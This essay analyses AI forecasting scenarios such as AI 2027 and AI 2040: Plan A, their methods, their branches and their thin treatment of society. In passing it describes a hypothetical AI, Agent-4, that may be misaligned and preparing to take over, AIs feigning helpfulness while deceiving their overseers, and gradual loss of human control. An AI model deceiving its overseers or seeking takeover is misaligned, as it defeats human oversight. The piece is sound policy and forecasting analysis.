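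The second comes from an unpublished scenario that he wrote while working at OpenAI. In it, one company pulls ahead and begins an intelligence explosion. Its competitors, a couple of months behind, now have a reason to raise the alarm about safety and call for regulation and transparency, because strict rules would no longer hurt them the most. To notice this, a forecaster has to specify who is ahead at a particular date and by how much, which a trend in the best model's performance doesn't show.

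In one tabletop exercise, the players had AIs that were mildly superhuman and thought at 50 times human speed, and somebody suggested using them to build a reliable lie detector. This changed the negotiations between the United States and China, because each side could test the other's leaders daily and ask whether they knew of any violations. To cheat, a country would have to hide the violation from its own chain of command. The president then started testing people at home for loyalty, and a number of them failed. A coup and a countercoup followed.

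These ideas are conjectures. Kokotajlo thought that a reliable lie detector was "probably possible" for such AIs, and the ideas that follow depend on his being right. But once someone has raised the question, a specialist in deception can judge whether the device is feasible, and a forecaster can put a probability on it. Kokotajlo tells these stories to illustrate what the method can do, so they don't show how often it produces anything useful.

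Writing out a scenario can also give the writer reason to doubt it. Kokotajlo told Collier that he sometimes starts with a possibility he expects, tries to write it out, and finds plot holes he can't fix. Conversely, a possibility that seemed crazy may turn out to consist of steps that each make sense. A plot hole is only modest evidence against a possibility, since it may reflect the writer's ignorance, but the writer then knows what to find out next.

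### Skipped periods, sudden jumps and fixed dates

The method works only if the writer doesn't skip the difficult parts. A writer who can't see how two governments would reach an agreement in 2028 can resume the story in 2030 with the agreement in force, and both writer and reader may miss the gap. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that writing concretely can make authors more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over. It recommends outside reviewers, who are more likely to ask about those parts.

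Sudden jumps are a related problem. *AI 2040*, the group's scenario of July 2026, spends most of the 2030s on a cautious slowdown. In 2040 its characters hand certain powers of government to AI systems, and an intelligence explosion starts soon afterwards. Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the explosion starts so quickly "just for narrative flow". He thinks people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure that superintelligence is safe. Readers who treat the 2040 date as a forecast will be misled, because it was chosen to suit the plot.

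Even a careful story can become too much work to correct. The *AI 2027* team made its compute forecast early and copied the results into the story, and Lifland told Filan that the team could adjust those numbers later without changing much else. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and influenced the spacing of milestones, such as the gap between automating coding and automating all AI research. But moving the intelligence explosion itself would have taken so much work that the team made few changes, even though Kokotajlo's median had shifted past 2027 by publication. These two forecasts therefore mostly explained the team's reasoning and did not determine the dates in the story.

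A date is much harder to change than a quantity of chips. If AI automates coding a year later, China has had another year to catch up or fall behind, the companies have more computing power, and the next presidential election is a year closer. The writers would have had to reconsider every later period, because each depends on those facts.

Writers can reduce rewriting by settling the timing before they polish the prose. They can also date events from a milestone in early drafts, for instance "four months after the superhuman coder", and fill in calendar dates at the end. This won't work for elections and other events with fixed dates.

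### Branching

A branched scenario has one history up to a decision and two or more continuations after it. *AI 2027* splits when the committee votes on whether to slow down. Its authors thought the race ending was more likely, and wrote the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would look like and which decisions it would depend on.

Adding a branch to a scenario takes less work than writing a second scenario because the branches share everything before the split. It also isolates the effect of one decision. But the branches share any mistakes in the common part. If AI fails to automate coding in 2027, both endings of *AI 2027* are wrong for the same reason, so a branched scenario can't replace a set of scenarios that differ from the beginning.

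Kokotajlo hoped that other writers would write more branches of the tree. He told Sun that readers who could see many different scenarios would be less likely to mistake one of them for a certainty. David Abecassis, an early reviewer, wrote another branch of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, and named three existing ones that would have qualified, including *A History of The Future* and *AI and Leviathan*. Only about 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were very low quality. That isn't surprising, since the prize would have paid one person for a few weeks at most, and a scenario on the scale of *AI 2027* takes much more work than that.

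The team couldn't write the branch it most wanted, a good ending that still worked if alignment took much longer than a few months. Lifland told Filan that the team regarded OpenBrain's quick success in the slowdown ending as partly luck.

Much of the difficulty comes from earlier events in the story. China has stolen OpenBrain's model weights and is a few months behind, so OpenBrain can pause for only a few months before it loses its lead. A longer pause requires China to pause too. The two governments would have to agree very quickly, without trusting each other, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. In both endings the two countries eventually make a deal, but only after superintelligence exists, which is too late to buy time for alignment research.

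Lifland considered the failed attempt valuable in itself. It is fair evidence that a long slowdown is hard to reach from the situation in the story's 2027, but weaker evidence that one is impossible, because a story with different politics or an earlier start on verification might get there. The team's next large project included both changes.

### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

*Scenario scrutiny* is the AI Futures Project's name for testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer starts with one proposal and looks for its weak points, whereas scenario planning of the kind Shell practised uses several stories to explore what might happen. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story is passing up an action that would obviously serve their interests.

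The group's example of AI liability shows how the test works. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause, and events then unfold as in *AI 2027*. In late 2027, OpenBrain is using its newest system, Agent-4, internally to speed up research by a factor of 50. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

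OpenBrain can carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and lose the lead to DeepCent. The group couldn't see how the liability law would affect that choice, which is the main problem in this story. The law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but Agent-4 hasn't been released to the public, and if it takes over, there will be no working courts to sue in.

A supporter of liability can reply that the story is wrong. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts will still exist afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. The supporter can also reply that nobody offered liability as a complete solution. The group accepts both replies. For a modest policy, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to change the expected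 course of events to reach it.

The result therefore depends heavily on which story the tester uses. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research by a factor of 50 has little reason to drop liability because of Agent-4. But the exercise does make the supporter say which future the policy is for. A single plausible success story is also only a minimum requirement. The group compares it to the drawings a builder submits with a bid. A client should refuse a bid without drawings, but shouldn't accept every bid that has them.

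The equilibrium question also has a weakness. A reader objected under the group's post that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim, so a writer who assumes that countries follow their interests will mispredict their actions. The group allows for ignorance and failures of coordination, but wants the writer to explain why whenever an actor misses an opportunity. That rule seems fair, and a story can still include an impulsive president as long as the policy doesn't depend on those impulses being helpful.

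### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The group applied the test to its own proposals while writing a prescriptive scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In July 2026, Axios reported on the scenario, which sets out a plan for a verified slowdown. A forum post, *ai 2040 plan a thread*, lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as the authors. In its announcement post, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for.

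*AI 2027* had each government do roughly what the authors expected, which made a long slowdown unbelievable. The authors supplied the missing ending by changing that forecasting rule. Alexander explains that under the new rule America makes only good decisions "by narrative fiat", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that benefits them. The authors could now assume a wise American president, but they still had to explain why China would agree.

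Kokotajlo's earlier idea about lagging companies, applied to countries, is part of the explanation. China is behind, so a deal that holds both sides to the same pace improves its position. Alexander adds that China has its own worries about social disruption and losing control of AI.

The two sides also need a way to catch cheating. When the authors first wrote the deal into the story, they saw that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". They could have missed this gap if they had simply recommended a verified agreement. Finding it also changed which real-world policies they thought were urgent.

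In the finished story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and by about 2030 the United States and China are implementing the deal. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep developing AI within a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and spend the following years using them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, compared with a forecast of 2030 without the deal.

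The length of the slowdown is based on calculation as well as preference. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They think a secret project using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the parties have to end the slowdown before then. Treaties also tend to fail eventually (Alexander cites the lapse of the New START arms treaty in 2026), and better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. Readers who reject the 2040 date can check which of these estimates they disagree with.

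Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the Plan A team gives the plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Plan A is a recommendation, so these odds are a less serious problem than they would be for a story presented as a best guess. It matters more whether trying for the plan would help, even if the attempt only partly succeeds. Greenblatt argues that weaker versions would still be worth having because strong verification and transparency achieve much of the benefit. Alexander describes the plan as a floor, meaning that a politician with a different proposal should be able to say where it leads and why that is at least as good.

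### Forecast or recommendation?

Readers soon complained that they couldn't tell what the authors want from what they merely expect. Richard Ngo, who had helped to critique the drafts, called *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. An author of such a forecast leaves out events that are too unlikely as well as events that are too unpleasant. What remains is a mixture of goals, compromises and predictions, all in the same tense. (Ngo also thought that the plan neglected domestic politics.)

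*ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, discusses an argument by one of the plan's defenders that a consortium of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single global dictator. The critic doubted that China would accept a body in which democracies could outvote it, and couldn't tell what the scenario was claiming. The consortium may be a prediction about where transparency and mutual deterrence will lead, or it may be only a hoped-for bonus. Evidence about Chinese policy counts against the plan if the consortium is a prediction. The plan may survive without a consortium that is only hoped for, but then the consortium can't be cited as one of the plan's advantages.

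Alexander tells readers to treat good American decisions as wishes and Chinese ones as predictions, but much of the story isn't a decision by either country. For example, researchers solve alignment by about 2040, and readers can't tell from his rule whether the authors expect that or just assume it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a decade would probably be enough if the world carried out Plan A really well, but that he wasn't sure.

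*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which answers a critic who had made a similar complaint, concedes much of this. Its authors wish they had done better, and they call the problem an inherent difficulty of the format. They point to a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", written partly to clarify which claims are which. They still think other formats are worse, because the author of an ordinary policy paper can avoid making any real claims about the future.

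That comparison is reasonable within limits. The consortium's critic had something specific to attack, which a paper calling for "international cooperation" would not have provided. But only the most committed readers will read a supplement. Thezvi expects that most people who discuss the plan will never read even the main text and will know it from a few sentences, including one saying that superintelligence arrives by 2040.

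Ngo advised the authors to take out the dates. Thezvi disagrees, because a story of this kind needs dates and critics would have mocked one without them. But he also reports that the authors, like Ngo, would prefer a slower handover to AI than the one they wrote. If so, the most prominent number in the scenario doesn't reflect what they want or expect to happen.

Writers could address much of this in the story itself by briefly noting beside each major event whether they recommend it, expect it if others follow their recommendations, or chose it to keep the plot moving. *AI 2027* already had footnotes and expandable boxes that could have held such notes. Some events would need two labels. For example, the authors want China to accept the deal, and their own rule also requires them to believe that it would.

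## Why AI scenarios say more about the technology than about society

*AI 2027* contains few social events to which a writer could add notes of that kind. Most of it is about what AI systems can do, what goals they have, and how two governments compete over them.

### A count of the paragraphs

*AI 2027* tells a single story from mid-2025 to October 2027, then splits into two endings. The table sorts the roughly 100 paragraphs in the main text of the shared story by main subject. "Technology" covers what the AIs can do, how OpenBrain trains them and whether they are aligned. "Governments and rivalry" covers officials, spies, China and the protection of the model weights. "Ordinary life" covers jobs, consumers, protest, the press and public opinion.

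| Period | Technology | Governments and rivalry | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2025 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| January to March 2027 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| April to June 2027 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| July to September 2027 | 16 | 13 | 4 |
| October 2027 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 58 | 36 | 9 |

Some paragraphs mix subjects, so another reader's count would differ by a few, but ordinary life would still make up around a tenth of the total. The count excludes the expandable boxes, none of which is about ordinary life.

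In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the closest 2025 comes to daily life is an advertisement for an agent that can order a burrito. A footnote describes one small social change, in which most people are reluctant at first to let an agent buy things unsupervised but get used to it over a few years. Early 2026 is mainly about faster research, and mid-2026 is entirely about China. The turmoil among junior programmers and the Washington protest come in late 2026, in a single paragraph that also describes the stock market rising 30% in a year.

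AI 2027 has no paragraph mainly about ordinary people in its account of January to June 2027. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. When officials wonder in May whether an economic crisis is coming, they still have some time, because a model that only the company can use won't put anyone outside it out of work.

AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, says the most about daily life in its section on July 2027. OpenBrain releases a cheap model that outperforms the company's typical employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, studios produce polished video games in a month, and 10% of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend. Only 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain, and 60% disapprove. The August section has 12 paragraphs on geopolitics, in which only part of one sentence mentions that the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance.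 The September section again leaves out ordinary people. The October section includes them when the leaked memo causes a backlash and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

Both endings include more about society, but most of it comes after superintelligence. The slowdown ending includes payments to displaced workers, a presidential election and a basic income. The two endings share a passage on job losses almost word for word, in which AIs in government manage the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", even though those AIs are loyal to their human overseers in one ending and preparing to take over in the other. The similarity makes some sense, since a deceptive AI would try to look helpful. But the passage doesn't explain how the AIs would make millions of people content to lose their work.

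The research behind the story is just as uneven. The published supplements cover compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems, but not politics, employment or public opinion.

### Reasons the authors give

The authors have said several things that bear on the imbalance, although they didn't offer them as a defence of it.

One reason is the subject they chose. In the foreword to the printable edition, they write that society is "nowhere near prepared" for superintelligence and that very few people have described a plausible path through its development. They wanted to describe one. Much of a story about how companies develop superintelligence will naturally take place inside a company.

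Another reason is the forecasting method. Kokotajlo's team say their forecast up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They had no such trends for politics, and Kokotajlo warned against reading too much into the team's election guess in an interview with Jasmine Sun for jasmi.news.

AI 2027 also gives a reason within the story why the public reacts so little. OpenBrain's models are best at AI research, and the company cites this skill as a reason to tell the public less. The public's idea of what AI can do therefore falls further behind, and people can't respond to systems they have never heard of.

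Social detail can still be important. Kokotajlo told Sun that he admired *A History of The Future* partly because it covers politics and ordinary people's lives as well as the technology and alignment. By that standard, the thin treatment of ordinary life in *AI 2027* is a weakness.

### Reasons a reader can infer

One obvious possible explanation is that the team knows more about AI than about society. The team biographies on the site mention AI safety research, AI policy, competitive forecasting, computer science and blogging, but no economics, sociology or labour history. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* describes the team as well qualified to forecast capabilities, but expresses far more doubt about its account of deployment, revenue and how states behave. Still, dozens of experts in AI governance commented on the drafts, and about a third of the paragraphs cover governments, so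 a lack of expertise explains the absence of workers better than the absence of legislators.

Writers also start with the technology because it can be measured, but that is a poor reason to stop there. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* were often very uncertain. The review points out that Lifland's 80% interval for the time needed to acquire one remaining skill ran from two weeks to 18 months. His interval for making the AI cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. The team wrote dated events anyway, and it could have done the same for unemployment, since governments publish unemployment figures every month.

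Social outcomes may also branch faster than technical ones. If an AI doubles the speed of coding, forecasters next have to estimate how much faster research goes, which is a fairly narrow question. If the same AI costs 200,000 programmers their jobs (an invented figure), they may retrain, take worse jobs, organise or vote for someone who promises to ban it. Politicians and employers then respond to whatever they do. Four possible responses at each of three steps already produce 64 paths. Relations between nuclear powers also branch quickly, but the team handled those with tabletop exercises, and it could have included a trade union leader and a state governor in the same exercises.

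The short takeoff can't be the main reason for the imbalance, because the table shows the same pattern before the takeoff begins. Ordinary life gets 2 of the 27 paragraphs on 2025 and 2026, and 7 of the 76 on 2027. The scenario could have described how people were adapting during the two relatively calm years, but it mostly describes training methods and the Chinese government. A short takeoff does give society little time to react. Nine months separate the superhuman coder of March 2027 from the superintelligence of December, and the public first hears of Agent-4 in October, which leaves hardly enough time to pass a law.

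Secrecy inside OpenBrain is a better explanation for the scenario's focus on technology in the first half of 2027, when the decisive events happen in secret. It doesn't explain that focus in 2026, when the company is still releasing its models and firms are using them.

Some critics suspect that the *AI 2027* team simply wanted to show humanity losing control. The Inference Magazine review says that the scenario can be read as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' beliefs, and that it resembles a rationalisation worked backwards from the ending. Kokotajlo denied to Sun that the team had any particular lesson in mind. He may well be sincere, but authors who consider loss of control the greatest danger will still work hardest on the steps that lead to it. This selection and the choice of subject probably explain more of the imbalance than expertise or measurement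 does.

### Does superintelligence settle everything else?

There is a serious argument for this imbalance. If AI becomes much better than people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027, its goals, or the wishes of whoever controls it, will determine wages, laws and nearly everything else. Whether unemployment was 5% or 9% the year before will hardly matter. A writer with limited time should then concentrate on the AI's goals and who controls it.

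The argument holds only if the takeoff ends before society can respond, and if society's behaviour before the takeoff doesn't affect who builds superintelligence, when they build it or how carefully.

*AI 2027* contradicts the second assumption. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and public pressure is one of the two reasons given. In the race ending, the public is just as angry, but the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten describes both countries pursuing full automation "over public objections". Humanity's survival therefore depends on two committee members changing sides, but the story doesn't explain why pressure moves them in only one ending, or what the members fear from Congress, the courts or the voters when they vote. The slowdown ending mentions such a fear months later, when the committee gives both major parties equal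 access to its AI, partly because it expects Congress, the public and the courts to react badly if it decides the election. The pressures behind the earlier vote are also social details, and they matter as much in this story as anything about Agent-4.

The forecast's first assumption is that a superhuman coder would make AI research five times faster. The Inference Magazine review puts the figure between 1.2 and 3, because laboratories are short of computing power for experiments rather than short of code. A researcher may have to test a new design at ten or more increasing sizes before a company will risk it in a major training run, and each test can take days or weeks. In the story, OpenBrain has only about 25 high-end chips to run experiments for each of its 200,000 AI coders. The reviewer would rather have a sixth as many coders and a fifth more computing power for experiments.

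The difference matters a great deal for society. A step that would take humans four years takes just under ten months at a multiplier of 5, 16 months at 3, and 40 months at 1.2. The United States holds national elections every two years, so at least one would fall within a 40-month step. The reviewer's range is also a judgement. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the bottom of that range is too low. But it is much weaker evidence for a multiplier of 5, let alone for the multipliers of 25 and 250 later in the forecast.

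Society also affects the speed of a takeoff by paying for it. According to the review, the companies in *AI 2027* spend 80–87% of their computing power in 2027 on research and the rest on serving customers. Investors will fund that only if they expect large profits, and profits depend on how many firms reorganise their work around AI, as an insurance company might do with its claims department. If adoption is slow, revenue is lower, companies buy fewer chips for research, and the next model comes later, which could delay superintelligence.

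The reviewer also thought the story's revenue forecasts were far too high, partly because OpenAI itself expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029, while the story's leading company nearly reaches that two years earlier. Kokotajlo has since replied to a different critic that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. That counts against the reviewer's forecast but supports the link between sales and research, because customers have been paying for AI sooner than expected and their money helps to build the next system.

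### Can people slow development down?

Events up to 2026 give some idea of whether society can change the pace of AI development. Three kinds of action affect that development very differently.

State law has had the least effect on the speed of AI development. After SB 1047 failed, California passed a milder law, SB 53, most of which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These reports may give regulators and the public earlier warning, which people in *AI 2027* lack. But the law doesn't limit how capable a system may be or how fast a company may build it.

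Limits on data centres would affect AI progress more directly. In *AI 2027*, American AI uses 33 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026, and the main text doesn't mention any county refusing planning permission. In reality, residents have objected to data centres' noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects. The effect on AI is hard to judge from that figure, because a company refused by one county can often build in another, so a blocked site doesn't necessarily mean fewer chips overall. If most places refused, companies would run short of computing power, and compute would fall below the straight-line trends behind the forecast.

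AI companies have the most direct control over the pace of development. A company that holds back a training run slows down at once, whereas a new law can take years to have any effect. Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown is therefore important evidence. In *AI 2027*, companies ask for regulation once they are losing, and OpenBrain's chief executive proposes going on at almost full speed. Amodei, by contrast, heads one of the leading companies. But a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, and its rivals may not join it.

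People may be able to steer the technology, but the public's influence has mostly been indirect, so it would be wrong to assume that angry voters will stop it. A scenario writer has to ask what would make a company hold back, and for how long. The reasons may include fear of an accident, lawsuits, employees who threaten to leave, and the risk of harsh laws later. Most of these are social causes, even when a company's leaders make the decision.

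The story's treatment of states has a similar problem. The Inference Magazine reviewer objects to a scene in which the committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China. The reviewer argues that great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence, even the appearance of a decisive advantage, and that both sides would want to verify the other's capabilities. A writer can still have leaders behave recklessly, as real ones sometimes do, but has to give them a reason.

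A scenario can also lose readers if its premises are unconvincing. Faster, Please!, a newsletter sceptical of *AI 2040*, proposes that if one key premise of a serious AI scenario is plainly absurd, readers may reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. That rule is too harsh, because a president's odd behaviour in a story doesn't make its forecast of computing power wrong. But later events in a scenario often depend on what the president does.

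### The case for slow diffusion

Other critics accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that the world would change soon afterwards. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter on AI, argues that an AI that can do everything better than the best humans isn't necessarily doing it. The newsletter agrees with most of the story's predictions for 2025 and 2026, including the job losses. It disagrees with what follows because it thinks the story makes the step from inventing superintelligence to transforming the world look trivial.

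It lists eight kinds of friction that would slow that step. People in power may panic and shut a project down, or fail to notice that it matters. Crowds may protest against mass unemployment, workers in their fifties can't easily change how they have always worked, and authorising such a system takes a lot of paperwork. Robots take longer to manufacture than software takes to update. Investors may also lose patience if their spending doesn't show up in economic growth.

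These frictions are a strong objection to parts of the endings, such as the conversion of car factories to produce a million robots a month by the middle or end of 2028, but a weaker one to the takeoff itself. In the first nine months of 2027, OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to do AI research on its own computers. That work doesn't depend on middle-aged clerks changing their habits or on getting a permit for each experiment. The newsletter concedes that some of its frictions may turn out to be irrelevant, and that concession matters most for the takeoff.

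Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that AI will change the world as those did, over decades and through many human decisions.

The word "progress" tends to lump together several processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies build products with them, people start to use the products, and organisations eventually restructure to make the most of them. The last step is usually the slowest. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they gained fairly little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the buildings, the layout and the work around many small motors.

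AI is adopted even more slowly for risky uses, and for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but independent researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals and regulators that have seen such failures will want evidence before they let an AI make decisions, and gathering it takes time however capable the next model is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a scenario that ends soon after the invention leaves out most of what happens, including most of the opportunities to influence it.

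Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape the limits that earlier technologies faced, even though those technologies couldn't improve themselves or manage their own introduction. They argue that organisations can learn much of what they need only by trying things in the real world, and that some trials can't safely be rushed. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since a very capable system can still have only the authority that people give it.

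The two camps later looked for common ground in a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about when it will arrive and what will happen just before and after.

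The agreement is awkward for *AI 2027*. If AI is a normal technology until that point, both camps should expect adoption, habits and institutions to shape its effects for the first year or two of the story. Yet *AI 2027* devotes two of the 27 paragraphs covering that period to ordinary life.

### Ngo's criticism of *AI 2040*, and Kokotajlo's reply

Richard Ngo raised both politics and diffusion in his critique of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project had paid him as a part-time consultant and asked him to publish his remaining objections, so he wasn't entirely independent, as he acknowledges. The group did not review the text before he posted it.

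*AI 2040* centers on stopping a race with China. Ngo expects AI to cause serious trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks this will make their leaders cautious. In the United States, he expects conflict between the parties. Republicans remember a decade of censorship on social media and fear something similar from AI, while Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. In China, the conflict would be between the Communist Party and the population. AI could help the party with surveillance but also give people new ways to express discontent, and Chinese leaders care a great deal about stability.

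He adds that at the height of the Cold War, conflicts over civil rights and the Vietnam War still dominated American politics, and the country never competed with the Soviet Union as hard as it could have if united. He also thinks a treaty grounded in existing domestic regulation would be sturdier than one imposed from above, which leaders could use to increase their power at home.

This usefully corrects a story in which each country acts almost as a single person, but it doesn't show that caution will win. Leaders who feel weak at home sometimes look for an enemy abroad, and an American president might promise to beat China because voters are anxious about jobs. Ngo himself regards the outcome as open. But a writer who leaves out domestic trouble will misjudge the race, whether that trouble makes a race more or less likely.

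Second, Ngo thinks that if people 10 or 20 years ago had seen today's AI benchmark results, they would have imagined a transformed world, with AIs holding political power, making far-reaching scientific discoveries or at least wiping out many white-collar jobs. He finds the real effects so far underwhelming, apart from AI companies' revenues.

Ngo offers three possible causes without claiming to know which is right. AI systems may rely more on memory than people do, so they do well on problems like those in their training and less well elsewhere. The economy may have weak links, steps that AI can't yet do and that delay everything else. He favours the third explanation, that clever work doesn't automatically add up to progress. Psychology has had thousands of able researchers, but many of its published results failed when others repeated the experiments, and he thinks the field has made little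 solid progress in decades. A million copies of a brilliant AI might also make little progress.

One reply to Ngo disputed the thought experiment. If, instead of exam results, the time traveller had reported AI's time horizon (say, three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability), listeners might have predicted roughly the coding business that now exists. On this view, people in the past misjudged what it takes to pass an exam, and there is no mysterious gap. This is a good point, but it applies mainly to programming, where AI has been most useful. It explains less about medicine or law, where AI's high exam scores have led to less change.

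Kokotajlo objected most strongly to Ngo's claim that the team had accepted a fast takeoff uncritically. He pointed to years of published predictions about how AI would spread and affect society, and said that they had been fairly accurate overall. He admitted that *What 2026 Looks Like* had overestimated some effects, above all AI-powered persuasion. But he had underestimated others. Besides revenue, he said, AI had contributed more to economic growth than either of his scenarios predicted. (Whether social predictions generally turn out worse than technical ones is a matter for grading.)

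He also argued that a company's use of AI to speed up its own research counts as an effect on the real world, and is probably the most important kind. This effect is also arriving sooner than almost everyone expected.

Kokotajlo is right that an effect doesn't have to be visible to the public to matter. If AI is shortening the time to the next model, counting lost jobs or new medicines will miss it. But his reply is a weaker answer to Ngo's question, because AI research happens at a few companies whose staff are unusually keen to use AI and can test most of their results on a computer. Rapid change there doesn't show that hospitals, courts or ministries will change nearly as fast. Both men may be right, with laboratories changing very quickly while most people's working lives change slowly. *AI 2027* describes the laboratory half of such a world in detail.

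### When the danger runs through society

The critics so far mostly argue that society will slow AI down or soften its effects. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control through changes in society, even if no AI stages a takeover.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. An institution that badly mistreats the people it depends on tends to weaken itself.

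AI weakens institutions' dependence on people through a series of decisions that each seem sensible. A firm replaces its clerks because its competitors have done so. A government collects most of its revenue from AI companies, and then has less to fear from citizens who stop working or paying tax. People spend more of their time with AI companions and on AI-written entertainment. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, citizens with little economic power find it harder to win political protection, and weaker political protection makes it easier for firms to do without their labor. No single step looks like a catastrophe, but by the end people may have no practical way to reverse the process.

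This challenges the argument that superintelligence determines everything else, because here the loss of control comes from details that are secondary in that argument. It also undermines the comforting view of slow diffusion, because people may not use the extra time to act if every step seems profitable and harmless.

The paper's weakness is that it describes a direction without dates, so readers can't easily tell how fast the process is supposed to go or which event would count against it. Its argument also depends on people with votes, courts and a good deal of property failing to protect themselves over many years. Rich countries already support many people who don't work, including pensioners, and don't treat them as useless. One possible reply is that pensioners live among workers whose labour still pays for the state, and who expect to be pensioners themselves. Nobody has yet observed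 a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* briefly shows that world. By 2029 most people have a basic income or a makeshift government job, and the story compares the state to a poor country with giant oil fields, because nearly all its revenue will come from AI companies. Governments that live on oil money are often unresponsive to their citizens. The story later raises the question of whether the committee that controls the AIs will give up its power, but it doesn't describe what happened between 2025 and 2029 to the unions, parties and taxpayers who might have forced the committee to do so.

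## How to write the social consequences

Other writers have described the kind of years that *AI 2027* skips, and three of their scenarios use methods a new author can copy. Robin Hanson, an economist, assumed one technology and worked out what society would result. Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, wrote subplots about work, politics and culture alongside the technology. The Centre for Future Generations varied how fast AI improves and who controls it, and described a different society for each case.

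### Deriving a society from one technology

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and cheaply run a working copy on a computer. He calls the copy an *em*, short for emulation. An em has the original person's memories and habits, and computers can duplicate it exactly or run it faster or slower than a human thinks. Hanson then applies standard results from economics and other sciences to one area of life after another.

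Hanson, for example, derives wages from the cost of copying a worker. Today a firm that wants another excellent lawyer has to compete for one, because training lawyers takes years. In Hanson's scenario, the firm can copy an excellent lawyer for little more than the cost of a computer. New copies enter the market as long as lawyers earn more than they cost to run, so competition pushes their pay down towards that cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once some 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. He infers that low wages would lead copies to work long hours, perhaps 12 in each day as they experience it, and that poverty would return them to the values of farming societies, such as order, hierarchy and religion.

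Hanson bases the shape of cities on physics. A person reacts in roughly a tenth of a second, and an em running 1,000 times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light can travel only 15 kilometres and back in that time, so two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Most ems therefore crowd into a few dense cities.

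Hanson gives reasons for his conclusions about pay, housing and family life, whereas *AI 2027* has nothing comparable. A labour economist can dispute Hanson's argument about wages without knowing how anyone would scan a brain.

In exchange, Hanson says little about when or how ems will arrive. He expects cheap ems within perhaps a century. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, complains that Hanson discusses the creation of the first ems only in parts of chapters 12 and 28, when it belongs at the beginning. Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That assumption looks weak now that language models do hours of programming work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages depends mainly on workers being cheap to copy, and language models are too. His chapters on love and religion depend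 much more on the workers having human minds.

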